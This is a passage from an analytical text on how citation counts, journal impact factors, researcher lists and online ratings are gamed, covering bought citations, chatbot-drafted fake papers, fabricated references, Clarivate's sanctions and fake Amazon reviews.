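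Richardson traced many of that person's citations to two fake journals. Only Google Scholar and PhilPapers indexed them. PhilPapers, an online catalog of philosophy, had passed their articles on to Google Scholar. One article was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT. Another, on the design of concrete foundations, had 25 references, of which 10 were works of literary criticism by a single author. The two journals held 385 distinct articles with a median of about 80 references, and around 3,000 references appeared in more than one article. Richardson concluded from a rough analysis that the operation had served dozens of clients, and possibly hundreds.

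Some of the apparent customer's other citations came from irrelevant papers in journals that the Web of Science does index, including some published by Elsevier, Wiley and Springer Nature. If the seller arranged those citations too, a selective index offers less protection than it seems to. Nobody has shown that the seller did, and irrelevant references also get into good journals through carelessness.

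PhilPapers removed all the articles from both journals within about a week of Richardson's analysis. Google has been less thorough. In 2024, Richardson and other researchers made a cat named Larry the most-cited cat on Google Scholar by posting fake papers on ResearchGate that cited work in the cat's name. Google removed the cat's citations within a week of the news coverage, but a year later it still had not removed citations from other fake papers that the group had shown to be bought. Such manipulation predates current language models. Ike Antkare, an invented scientist, became one of the most-cited scientists on Google Scholar 15 years earlier.

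A salaried researcher can easily afford $300, so buyers probably differ from other researchers in knowing where to look and being willing to cheat, which Frankel and Kartik include in gaming ability. Cheap citations do little to equalize that ability as long as most researchers refuse to buy them.

### Fake papers written to be counted

Language models make it easier to inflate a citation count without buying citations. Smarsly tested this on his own Google Scholar profile in 2025. A colleague posted two papers, drafted with ChatGPT's help, on a web page without outside peer review. One cited 50 of Smarsly's works and the other cited 75. Google Scholar indexed both within three weeks of upload. His total rose from 2,555 to 2,615 after the first and from 2,629 to 2,715 after the second, and the two papers accounted for 125 of the added citations. The number of his papers with at least ten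 citations rose from 69 to 71, while his h-index stayed at 27.

The test shows only that the method can work, because it covers one profile and the papers were real scholarship that needed many of these references. A document can add only one citation to any given work, however long its reference list, so two documents add at most two citations to each of an author's papers. This is seldom enough to raise an h-index of 27.

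A researcher with twenty uncited papers would reach an h-index of 20 if twenty fake papers each cited all of them. That is higher than the 18 or so that Hirsch suggested for a full professor of physics. In 2015, someone who wanted to do this had to write twenty passable papers, hire a writer, or use a program that produced obvious nonsense. A chatbot can now draft all twenty in an afternoon.

Someone seems to have used this approach on several preprint servers. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how it came to light when Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, checked Google Scholar to see who had recently cited her. One of the citing papers, on Elsevier's preprint server SSRN, was a reworded version of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. None of its six authors existed, although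 three were listed at the same universities as the real authors. To Liebel, the text read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the original and change nothing else. But the reference list contained many works unrelated to the subject.

Liebel looked into one of the works that gained most from these references, a 2025 conference paper that then had 91 citations. Only four came from papers published by the two main professional societies in computing, and the rest were from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were fakes on SSRN. Liebel quickly found the articles they had copied by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. He also opened the arXiv preprints that supposedly cited the work and found no reference to it in any of them. Some of the 91 citations may therefore have been indexing errors or come from earlier versions of the preprints.

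SSRN had removed 11 of the 15 fakes for plagiarism by the time Retraction Watch contacted Elsevier, and it has since removed the other four. Nobody has established who uploaded the fakes. The researchers cited most often in them deny any involvement and say they asked for the papers to be removed. Nobody can identify the uploader from the citations, because a person can receive fake citations without asking for them, and Liebel notes that someone could even plant them to discredit a colleague.

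The language model probably helped by disguising the copied text. SSRN screens papers for plagiarism, so a word-for-word copy of a published preprint would be easy to catch. A reworded copy has a better chance of passing, and because it keeps the original's argument, it reads like a real paper, unlike the output of older nonsense generators. The forger carelessly left a citation to O'Brien in a fake that copied her work, and the network came to light because she happened to check.

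Machine-written papers are easy enough to find in Google Scholar, though most may have nothing to do with citation gaming. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a 2024 study, searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often used at the time, including "as of my last knowledge update". It found 227 papers and classified 139 of them as involving deceptive or undisclosed use of ChatGPT or a similar tool. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers.

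Those 139 papers are about 61% of a sample in which every paper contained a telltale phrase, not 61% of papers in general. The search could find only papers whose authors had failed to read their own text before posting it, and current models seldom produce such phrases. The study's lasting finding is that Google Scholar listed these papers among its ordinary results, with no way to filter them out, and that many existed in several copies on different sites. A steward that wanted to remove their citations would have to find every copy.

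### References to works that do not exist

A language model can corrupt reference lists even when nobody is trying to raise a count. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University who works on AI, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent sources, so he checked his references. The journal's editor still questioned one, which turned out to be a nonexistent work that the chatbot had added. Topaz told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*) that this experience led him to start counting such *fabricated references* in the published literature.

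Topaz and his colleagues published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined 2,471,758 open-access papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, with more than 125 million references between them. Their automated system looked for references that matched no existing work and used a language model to separate fabricated references from typing errors and abbreviated titles. Independent human reviewers checked its results. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the system could verify 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged was probably real.

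The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The number of fabricated references rose from about 4 to about 57 per 10,000 papers. False alarms cannot explain most of this increase, because even if every reference flagged in 2023 was genuine, the same error rate would account for only 4 of the 57. The newest figure could still be a little high, because very recent works are the most likely to be missing from the databases used to check references.

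The steep rise began in mid-2024. Biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with chatbots would have started to appear in large numbers at roughly that time. Topaz stresses that the audit did not establish the cause, and he thinks paper mills and changes in how journals review papers also played a part. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, another study from 2026, puts the number of fabricated references at about 146,900 for 2025 alone. This is some 36 times what the *Lancet* audit found for more than three years, so the two studies must differ greatly in which papers they cover, how they count, or both.

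Most of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit seem to reflect carelessness. Retraction Watch notes that 91% of them had only one or two fabricated references, and Topaz believes that many of these were honest mistakes. But 246 papers had three or more. In a 2025 paper on a narrow topic in urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check did not exist. In another case, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal in one year, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria, which looked more like the work of a paper mill.

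Fabricated references in papers like these are better evidence that nobody checked them than that anyone meant to inflate a citation count. A mill that wanted to raise a client's citations would have to cite the client's real works.

### Who gets the credit for a work that does not exist

A citation index counts a citation by matching the reference to a record of the cited work. If the work does not exist, there is normally no record to match, so nobody's citation count changes. The exceptions depend on how the index matches references.

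A fabricated reference may resemble a real work closely enough for a citation index to confuse the two. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference to a paper of his that he did not recognize. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. Although a strict index would have counted no citation, one that matched loosely by author and title might have counted a citation of the preprint, which would arguably have been fair if a chatbot had garbled a real source.

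Google Scholar also creates entries for some works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists. A nonexistent paper could get an entry this way and appear on a real author's profile. One such paper with one citation would add 1 to the author's total citations and would not change an h-index of 1 or more. The effect would matter only if many papers cited the same nonexistent work. Topaz worries about such repetition because later authors may copy false references and new language models may learn from them.

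Journals' citation counts might be more vulnerable to fabricated references than authors' counts. The impact factor uses citations to a whole journal, so a reference that names a real journal and a recent year could count toward it even if the article doesn't exist. That depends on whether the index requires a matching article.

In all these cases, any credit would go to people and journals that are already well known. The *Lancet* audit found that fabricated references typically carry the names of real, prominent researchers in the right field. In the urology paper, every invented reference named real urologists. The researchers named need not have done anything and may not know about it. These references would add slightly to the bias toward well-known people and journals that citation counts already have for other reasons.

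For now, fabricated references add very few citations. The audited papers have about 50 references each, so 57 fabricated references in 10,000 papers come to roughly one in 9,000, spread over thousands of different names. The apparent customer of Richardson's citation seller gained more than a thousand extra citations in one year. In the model's terms, fabricated references add a little luck to everyone's score, while bought citations add a great deal to the scores of the few people who buy them. Fabricated references mainly harm readers who follow a claim to its source and find nothing there. They also harm researchers whose real work was replaced by an invented reference, because they lose a citation without anyone noticing.

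At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz favors retracting a paper when the false references are central to its conclusions, and correcting it otherwise. Impact factors leave out citations from retracted papers, so retracting a paper with one invented reference and 49 genuine ones would also remove the genuine citations from other journals' impact factors.

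## How citation indexes detect and punish manipulation

A retraction removes one paper's citations, and only after a journal decides to act. Clarivate also checks citation totals each year before it releases new impact factors, looking for journals whose figures depend too heavily on their own citations or on those of another journal. If the pattern is unusual enough, Clarivate withholds the journal's impact factor for a year, which it calls *suppression*. The journal stays in the Web of Science, and readers can still see its older figures.

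In *The positive case for suppression*, Quaderi (2020), editor in chief of the Web of Science, defends the suppression of journals whose citation numbers are distorted. Clarivate has suppressed a small number of journals every year since 2005. Quaderi compares suppression to retraction, as a way of correcting the record without punishing anyone. Clarivate doesn't try to establish intent, usually the hardest part of a manipulation case to prove, because a distorted number misleads readers whether or not anyone meant to distort it. Editors whose journals lose an impact factor may still experience suppression as punishment.

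### How Clarivate tests a journal's citations

A journal cites itself when one of its papers cites another of its papers, even if the two have different authors. To find out whether a journal does this too much, Clarivate goes through four steps:

1. It works out what share of the citations in the journal's impact factor came from the journal itself.
2. It ranks all the journals in each subject category twice, with and without self-citations, and records how far the journal moves.
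3. It checks the share of self-citations among all the citations the journal receives and among all those it gives.
4. It compares the results with what is usual in the journal's category.

Clarivate's guide gives no cut-offs, but the company publishes results for the journals it suppresses. *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 of them for self-citation. Self-citations made up 49% to 92% of the citations in these journals' impact factors. At 92%, an impact factor of 1.0 would drop to 0.08 without self-citations.

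The shifts in rank ran from 13% to 43%. If Clarivate measures the shift against the size of the category, a journal that falls from 60th to 130th among 200 journals has a shift of 35%. The journals with the highest share of self-citations didn't always shift the most. *Annals of Phytomedicine* got 87% of its counted citations from itself and shifted 31%, while the *Lobachevskii Journal of Mathematics* got 49% and shifted 35%. The size of the shift depends partly on how close the other journals' impact factors are to each other. If forty journals have impact factors between 0.5 and 0.7, a journal that drops from 0.8 to 0.4 falls behind all forty.

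*Citation stacking* involves at least two journals. A donor journal cites a recipient unusually often, and the citations are concentrated on articles from the two years that count toward the recipient's impact factor. Suppose the recipient published 100 articles and reviews in those two years and they received 200 citations, giving it an impact factor of 2.0. If one donor supplied 62 of those citations (31%), the impact factor without them would be 1.38. Clarivate's imaginary category from the first section has ten journals with impact factors from 0.5 to 1.8. If the recipient joined that category, the donor's citations would lift it from fifth place to first.

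A large share can be innocent, because two journals on the same narrow subject will often cite each other. Clarivate therefore checks which years the donor cites. If the donor cited the recipient 75 times, and 62 of those citations were to papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor, the concentration is 83%. If the donor had cited ten years of the recipient's papers evenly, only 15 of the 75 citations would have been to those two years. Analysts also look for single items in the donor that cite almost nothing except the recipient. They don't suppress new journals for stacking, because a journal with no old papers can only receive citations to recent ones.

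Clarivate suppressed two pairs of journals for stacking in 2025. The shares in this example match one pair, in which *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, with a concentration of 83%. In the other pair, *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* supplied 17% of the citations in the impact factor of *Chemical Methodologies*, with a concentration of 87%. Clarivate withheld the impact factors of all four journals, including the two donors.

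Sami Sajjadifar, whose company publishes *Chemical Methodologies*, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the decision was "very wrong and dangerous". He denied any ties to the other journal and attributed the citations to overlapping subjects and recent breakthroughs. He also took the 17% to be the share of the donor's references that went to his journal, but Clarivate's figure is the share of his journal's citations that came from the donor. These can differ greatly, because a large journal can supply a sixth of a small journal's citations with a tiny fraction of its own references. Recent breakthroughs would explain why the citations went to new papers, but they should also have drawn citations from other journals, and Clarivate's published figures don't show whether they did.

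Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, found no integrity problems in an internal investigation and appealed. In a comment below the article, Alexander Magazinov reproduced a message he says he sent the journal in June 2024, asking how six of its papers came to cite one person at least 809 times. If that is right, the journal's editors may only have been careless about what a few authors cited, which Clarivate's test can't distinguish from an arrangement with another journal.

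It also looks for an unusual pair of journals, so citations spread across many journals are harder to notice. If the 62 citations came from ten journals, each would supply about 3%. A publisher with many titles or a paper mill that places papers in many journals could arrange this. When Clarivate sees a worrying pattern that neither test covers, it can issue an *editorial expression of concern*, telling readers to examine the data behind the impact factor.

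### Why the yearly counts show no clear trend

The number of suppressed journals has gone up and down considerably. Retraction Watch (2024) gives most of the counts for the years since 2020.

| Release | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals suppressed | 20 | 33 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 20 |

Before 2020, Clarivate looked only for extreme outliers. That year it began to compare each journal with others in its category and to count the citations a journal gives as well as those it receives. Because the test changed, these counts aren't good evidence that manipulation declined and then revived. The peak of 33 may reflect a better test. The fall to 3 could mean that journals were manipulating citations less or that they had learned how to avoid detection.

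The 2024 release added about 7,200 journals, and a Clarivate spokesperson said this was why suppressions had increased. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, puts that year's total at 21,848 journals, so coverage grew by roughly half while suppressions rose from 4 to 17. At the previous year's rate, there would have been about 6. The added journals could explain the rest only if they were suppressed at a much higher rate than the older ones. If the older journals again produced 4 cases, the added ones produced 13, almost seven times the older journals' rate. That is possible, because most of the added journals came from an index of less established journals.

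Clarivate suppressed a larger share of journals in 2020 than in 2024. In 2020 it suppressed 33 of just over 12,000 journals, or about 27 in every 10,000, compared with about 8 in every 10,000 in 2024. The 2026 release covers 22,643 journals, according to Clarivate's announcement, *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026), which does not include the number suppressed.

### The complaint from small fields

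Even an honest journal can look anomalous if it publishes most of the work on its subject. Taxonomists protested in 2020 when Clarivate suppressed *Zootaxa*, which publishes a large share of all descriptions of new animal species. Someone who describes a new beetle has to compare it with its relatives, which may well have been described in *Zootaxa* too. Clarivate restored the impact factors of *Zootaxa* and a journal of microbial taxonomy after both journals appealed.

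Quaderi acknowledges that a journal can have compelling editorial reasons for a high rate of self-citation, and says that comparing journals within categories allows for differences between subjects. This comparison helps only when the category resembles the journal's field. *Zootaxa*, a taxonomy journal, is compared with zoology journals in general, although most zoologists don't work on naming species.

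Four of the 16 journals that Clarivate suppressed for self-citation in 2025 were mathematics journals. Each got at least 49% of its counted citations from itself, which is hard to explain by a small field alone. But mathematicians cite relatively little, so their journals tend to have low impact factors that lie close together, and the same number of self-citations can move a journal farther in the rankings than it would in medicine. This makes a mathematics journal more likely to fail the rank test. The test isn't simply unfair, though, because self-citation in mathematics also does more harm to other journals.

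Appeals give a journal in this position some protection. Clarivate notifies publishers before the annual release and reconsiders a decision only if they send data that explain the pattern. A large publisher can have its own analysts prepare the data, while a university department that runs one journal may have nobody to do it.

### Holds and delistings

A suppressed journal loses its figures for one year, but a journal on hold may lose its place in the index. Clarivate's editors judge journals by 24 quality criteria, and since 2023 they have used AI-supported tools to help decide which journals to re-evaluate first. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* says that most holds last about six weeks on average. A delisted journal must normally wait two years to reapply. After the most serious breaches, Clarivate may also remove papers it has already indexed.

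As the previous section mentioned, about 85% of holds end in delisting, so Clarivate seldom resumes indexing a journal it has put on hold. This is encouraging if the initial review is accurate, but Clarivate decides both the holds and the delistings, and the figure doesn't include bad journals that are never reviewed. The number of those journals would be more useful for judging how well the index is protected.

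Since 2024, Clarivate has been willing to keep a journal in the index, or shorten its two-year wait, if the publisher investigates the problems and corrects the record. *Heliyon*, a Cell Press journal that covers almost every science, is the most prominent journal to keep its place. Clarivate put it on hold in September 2024 over concerns about quality. The journal's own audit found compromised peer review, irregular authorship, citation manipulation and "tortured phrases", odd wording created by swapping synonyms into copied text to disguise it.

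By the time Clarivate lifted the hold in May 2026, *Heliyon* had issued 1,197 notices about its papers, including 687 retractions, 317 corrections and 80 expressions of concern. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026) reports that Clarivate then indexed the papers it had missed, and that the journal was due to receive a new impact factor in October. But *Heliyon* had shrunk from more than 17,000 papers in 2024 to about 3,000 in 2025. Some universities and governments accept only indexed journals, so the hold gave many authors reason to publish elsewhere. Stricter screening may also have kept papers out, and the totals don't separate the two effects.

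Several other journals did lose their places after a long time on hold. Retraction Watch reported that *Cureus*, another very large journal, was one of them. Its *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) covers *Science of the Total Environment*, and its *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) covers a Taylor & Francis journal with suspected paper-mill activity.

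| Journal | On hold | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heliyon* | September 2024 to May 2026 | Restored | A new impact factor, but far fewer papers |
| *Cureus* | September 2024 to October 2025 | Delisted | It can reapply in October 2027 |
| *Bioengineered* | About a year, until May 2025 | Delisted | The publisher suspended submissions in July 2025 and retracted 119 papers in October 2026 |
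| *Science of the Total Environment* | Until November 2025 | Delisted | The journal retracted 165 papers in 2026 |

The date for *Cureus* comes from the journal and matches the standard two-year wait. Three of these holds lasted a year or more, far longer than the average. Clarivate says it may allow more time when a publisher is cooperating, and a journal with tens of thousands of papers takes a long time to audit. *Heliyon* made its corrections before the decision, while *Science of the Total Environment* retracted its 165 papers after it had been removed from the index. This difference is consistent with Clarivate rewarding early corrections, but two journals are too few to establish that it does.

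The impact factor formula slightly penalizes journals for retracting papers, although Clarivate says that it does not penalize retractions. Since 2025 the formula has left out citations to retracted papers but still counted the papers themselves in the denominator. A journal with 1,000 articles and 4,000 citations has an impact factor of 4.0. If it retracts 50 articles that had 6 citations each, its impact factor falls to 3.7. It would be 3.9 if the retracted articles were also removed from the denominator. A journal that left the same bad articles unretracted would keep its 4.0. The rule affected about 1% of journals in its first year, and none of them lost their impact factor because of it.

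### Researchers left off the Highly Cited list

Clarivate also publishes an annual list of Highly Cited Researchers, which a well-known university ranking uses. Analysts start with papers from an eleven-year period that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. They discard retracted papers and those with more than 30 authors, then draw up a list of candidates from the researchers who wrote the rest. They remove candidates for excessive self-citation, membership in apparent citation rings, implausibly high output, or retractions for misconduct.

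Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list* reports that these checks removed about 300 people (4.5% of candidates) in 2021 and about 2,000 (23%) in 2024. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* (2025) gives the figures for 2022, 2023 and 2025.

| List | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers excluded | about 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,045 | 2,400 |

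The 2025 list has 6,868 people, so the 2,400 exclusions come to about 26% of candidates. Clarivate's percentages imply that the pool grew from about 6,700 candidates in 2021 to 8,900 in 2024, and the increase in exclusions was more than three quarters as large. Manipulation could cause both increases by bringing many new people up to the level at which Clarivate considers them. Stricter checks would also increase exclusions, and Clarivate did tighten its checks. In 2022, for example, it began comparing candidates with Retraction Watch's database of retracted papers. The rise in exclusions is good evidence that Clarivate no longer accepts high citation counts alone, but weaker evidence of how fast cheating has grown.

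Of the people excluded in 2024, 1,177 (more than half) were in the cross-field category, which is for people whose highly cited papers are spread over several subjects. Someone who adds their name to many papers on different topics would tend to end up there.

In 2025, Clarivate stopped counting the highly cited papers of anyone it had excluded from its Highly Cited Researchers list the year before over integrity concerns. Clarivate's *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards* presents this as a way to make room for people whose work those papers had overshadowed. The rule can also affect co-authors. If a chemist has eight highly cited papers and wrote three of them with someone Clarivate excluded, only five count, which may be too few to make the list. She loses the three even if she did all the honest work in them. The rule gives researchers a reason to choose their collaborators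 carefully, but an early-career scientist may have had little choice.

Clarivate also began applying its criteria to everyone by algorithm. Previously, its staff had applied some of them by hand to particular regions and disciplines. About 70% of the people on one year's list usually return the next year, but only 60% did in 2025.

Of the 2,400 people excluded in 2025, 432 had published implausibly many papers. Most of them were based in China, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025). Clarivate attributes part of the high exclusion rate in China and some other Asian countries to a custom of naming senior researchers as authors of work in which they took little part. It adds that more of Chinese researchers' citations come from within China. Clarivate requires influence across a broad, international network, so an honest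 researcher whose readers are nearly all in one country can fail for the same reason as a member of a citation ring. The company warns that absence from the list does not necessarily signal a concern about integrity.

Clarivate's 2026 list of highly cited researchers, published on November 18, names 6,802 people. *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单* (王 and 宛, 2026) reports that the checks again covered excessive output, self-citation and unusual citation patterns. Neither that article nor Clarivate's Q&A page about the list gives the number of exclusions. Despite these checks, mainland China's share of the awards rose from nearly 20% in 2025 to 21%.

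### Why mathematics disappeared for two years

In 2023, Clarivate removed mathematics from its Highly Cited Researchers list. David Pendlebury, head of research analysis at Clarivate's Institute for Scientific Information, told Retraction Watch that a single topic had come to dominate the field and that this had "all the markings of people gaming".

This is easier in fields where papers receive few citations. Suppose a new mathematics paper needs 30 citations in a year to reach the top 1% of its field, while a molecular biology paper needs 300. The ring of ten authors in the previous section gave each member 45 extra citations a year. If each member's extra citations all went to one paper, all ten papers could reach the top 1% in mathematics but would fall far short in molecular biology. Since only 1% of papers can qualify, each paper the ring adds displaces another.

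If the ring's papers had taken the top places, deserving mathematicians would never have become candidates, and Clarivate could not have restored them by checking the candidates and removing suspicious names. Suppressing the entire field also withheld recognition from honest mathematicians, but it avoided endorsing the wrong people.

The field returned in 2025 with 65 researchers, after Clarivate found a way to filter the papers before choosing candidates. Clarivate also asked the mathematician Domingo Docampo to check its choices with an independent algorithm, which weights citations by the quality of the citing work. The algorithm's results agreed with Clarivate's. This is reassuring about the 65 names, but Docampo tested only people who had already been nominated, so his test can't show whether Clarivate overlooked anyone.

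### Secret thresholds

Clarivate publishes the criteria for its Highly Cited list but keeps the numerical thresholds secret and adjusts them every year. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) explains that publishing the thresholds might encourage gaming. This reasoning is sound but limited. If everyone knew that Clarivate excluded people whose self-citations exceeded 30% of their total, a careful manipulator would stop at 29%. Keeping the threshold secret forces them to leave a margin for error.

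Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Clarivate doesn't review individual cases on request, so someone it leaves out may never learn whether it was for a suspected citation ring, a mostly local readership or too few papers. Outsiders can check the published names, but not whether Clarivate treats countries and fields alike. In 2025, Fatiha Alabau-Boussouira pointed out that the mathematics list had attached another researcher's identifier to a mathematician of the same name. She later reported that Clarivate seemed to have corrected some of the errors. Nobody outside the company could have found a similar mix-up among the 2,400 people it excluded.

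Clarivate publishes the share of citations that each suppressed journal received from itself or from a donor journal, and publishers can appeal. An editor who saw that no journal on the 2025 suppression list had a self-citation share below 49% might conclude that 40% was fairly safe, though Clarivate compares journals within categories, which leaves some doubt about the threshold in any one field.

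### Other indexes and arXiv

Clarivate's sanctions work because authors care about being in the Web of Science. If Scopus, Elsevier's rival index, keeps a journal that Clarivate has removed, authors whose universities accept either index have less reason to leave. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Heliyon* story observed that several journals Clarivate had put on hold or delisted seemed unaffected in Scopus, including *Heliyon* and *Science of the Total Environment*. Elsevier publishes both, which gives it a conflict of interest, but one reader's impression is weak evidence that the conflict influenced any decision. Scopus may have judged the journals differently or acted with less publicity.

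Other databases use holds too. The US National Library of Medicine stopped adding articles from *Scientific Reports* to MEDLINE, its index of biomedical journals, while it reviewed whether to keep the journal. In Retraction Watch's *Scientific Reports on hold in PubMed while NLM reevaluates journal* (2026), the chief editor linked the review to the journal's significant growth in recent years. MEDLINE doesn't publish an impact factor, so this kind of hold protects readers' searches more than it protects a measure.

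Google Scholar's penalties are much weaker because it has no selective list from which to remove a journal. Manipulators who are caught lose their false citations but can start again the next day.

arXiv, a server on which researchers post preprints, can punish authors directly. By May 2026, Retraction Watch (2026) was listing an arXiv ban over hallucinated references among the week's news. A ban of this kind has an advantage over Clarivate's tests, because a fabricated reference is fairly easy to prove. The cited work either exists or it doesn't, whereas a real but irrelevant reference could come from a bribe, a favor or poor judgment.

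The ban will probably do little to protect citation counts, because fabricated references add almost nothing to them. It should mostly catch authors who didn't check what a chatbot had written, and would miss a forger who did.

A limit on the number of preprints could help more, since each fake paper adds at most one citation to any given work. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentioned an arXiv "preprint cap" in an October headline. How well a cap works depends on whether people can get around it with extra accounts or invented co-authors; the forger on SSRN used invented authors.

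### What journals do after a sanction

Suppression is meant to get a journal to change its habits and return with an accurate impact factor. Some publishers promised such changes in 2025. The editor of the *Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering* told Retraction Watch that the journal would check citations more strictly. MDPI, which took over the *Journal of Mind and Medical Sciences* after the period Clarivate examined, said that self-citation there was already improving. Springer was looking into five of its journals, and Taylor & Francis said it had begun to investigate one of its own before Clarivate contacted it.

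These statements come from people who wanted an impact factor back. Even if the statements are accurate, a fall in self-citation wouldn't show that manipulation had stopped, because a journal can replace its self-citations with citations from one cooperating journal or from many journals at once. A study of whether this happens would have to track where suppressed journals' citations came from over several years and compare them with similar journals that narrowly avoided suppression.

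Clarivate's account gives some reason to think that journals adapt. Clarivate says that distortion through self-citation used to be "both rare and extreme", and that it changed its method in 2020 because new problematic networks had appeared over time. Distortion could have become milder and more widespread because editors learned to avoid the old test, or because other journals took up the practice later.

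Journals have a strong incentive to switch. *Media Education* had the highest self-citation share on the 2025 list, with 92% of its counted citations coming from itself. If it stopped citing itself and nothing else changed, it would return with about a twelfth of its former impact factor.

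## Fake reviews, popularity counts and composite rankings

A seller who wants better ratings can look for strangers to post them, much as a journal that has to stop citing itself can look for other journals to cite it. Like citation counts, reviews, popularity counts and university rankings can be inflated by the people and institutions they measure. They differ in how many fakes it takes to change the result, what each fake costs, and who can detect them.

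### What ten ratings can do

A star rating is an average, so its sensitivity depends on how many ratings a product already has. If n ratings average a, then k new five-star ratings change the average to

(na + 5k) ÷ (n + k).

Ten fake five-star ratings can raise a product with 20 ratings from an average of 3.5 to 4.0 (from 70 stars over 20 ratings to 120 over 30). A shopper who hides everything below four stars, or an AI agent shopping on someone's behalf, will now see the product. With 2,000 ratings, the same rise would take 1,000 fake ratings. Small journals' impact factors are also easy to move, because they are averages over few papers.

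Because no rating can exceed five stars, each further increase in a product's average takes more fake ratings. If a product has 20 ratings averaging 3.5, raising the average to 4.0 takes 10 fake five-star ratings, and raising it to 4.5 takes 40. Later honest ratings also reduce the gain. If the product reaches 4.0 and the next 30 customers give an average of 3.5, it falls to 3.75. A bought citation, by contrast, stays in the count until someone removes it.

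### The market for five-star reviews

Many sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, tracked these groups for several months in 2020 and found about 23 active on a typical day. The groups had about 16,000 members each, though many people belonged to several, and sellers posted an average of 568 requests per group per day. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

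The seller asks a member to buy the product, wait about ten days and post a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, on average $6.24. To avoid alerting Amazon, sellers tell the reviewer which words to search for and what the product looks like instead of sending a link. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".

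Most of the cost of a fake review is the refund to the buyer. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. A fake review costs the seller the $15 product plus about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission, or roughly $19. Each genuine sale brings a profit of $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would cost about $24 and each sale would bring only $3, so the seller would need 8.1 extra sales.

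If the cheaper product is also the worse one, its seller has more reason to buy reviews. This would make gaming and quality negatively correlated, as Frankel and Kartik suspected for fake reviews. Some economic models predict instead that sellers of good products will buy more fake reviews, because a seller who expects satisfied customers gains more from being noticed. Fake reviews would then work like advertising and could even make ratings more informative.

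Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Only 94 of these products began recruiting in their first month on Amazon. Their average rating was at first 4.4, compared with 4.2 for competing products, but earlier campaigns that nobody observed may already have raised their ratings.

After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average weekly rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the increase in sales lasted longer. When recruiting stopped, sales dropped and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for young products. These one-star reviews focused on product quality more than others did. He and colleagues conclude that most sellers who bought reviews were deceiving customers rather than advertising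 good products. One-star reviews are an imperfect measure of how much customers lost, and well-known brands, which hardly appeared in the recruiting groups, may buy reviews through more private channels. Still, this is the best direct evidence about who games a rating, and it agrees with the paper-mill evidence from cancer research.

Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But they came after more than 100 days on average, usually after the campaign had ended. During one brief period of mass deletion, products that had just bought reviews missed the usual boost, which showed that faster action could work. Comparing these products with others that had bought reviews also showed that the fake reviews themselves had been raising sales.

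Platforms prefer to publish how many reviews they remove. Google, for example, said it blocked or removed more than 240 million reviews in 2024 for breaking its policies. Like Clarivate's counts of suppressed journals, this figure can't show whether cheating has grown, and it leaves out the fake reviews that Google missed.

### What machine-written reviews change

In the Facebook market, a chatbot can save the reviewer a few minutes of writing, but the seller still has to give away a product. Language models should therefore make much more difference on sites where anyone with an account can post a review without buying anything, because a fake review there takes little more than an account and some text.

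It is hard to say how common machine-written reviews are. Many estimates come from companies that sell detection software, and some machine-written reviews may not be fake, because a real customer may ask a chatbot to improve the English in a real complaint. People also write fake reviews themselves. Employees of the supplement company TruHeight wrote several thousand of the five-star reviews on its website, according to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The complaint also describes bots that ran social media profiles that passed for real people and posted software-generated comments on the company's pages.

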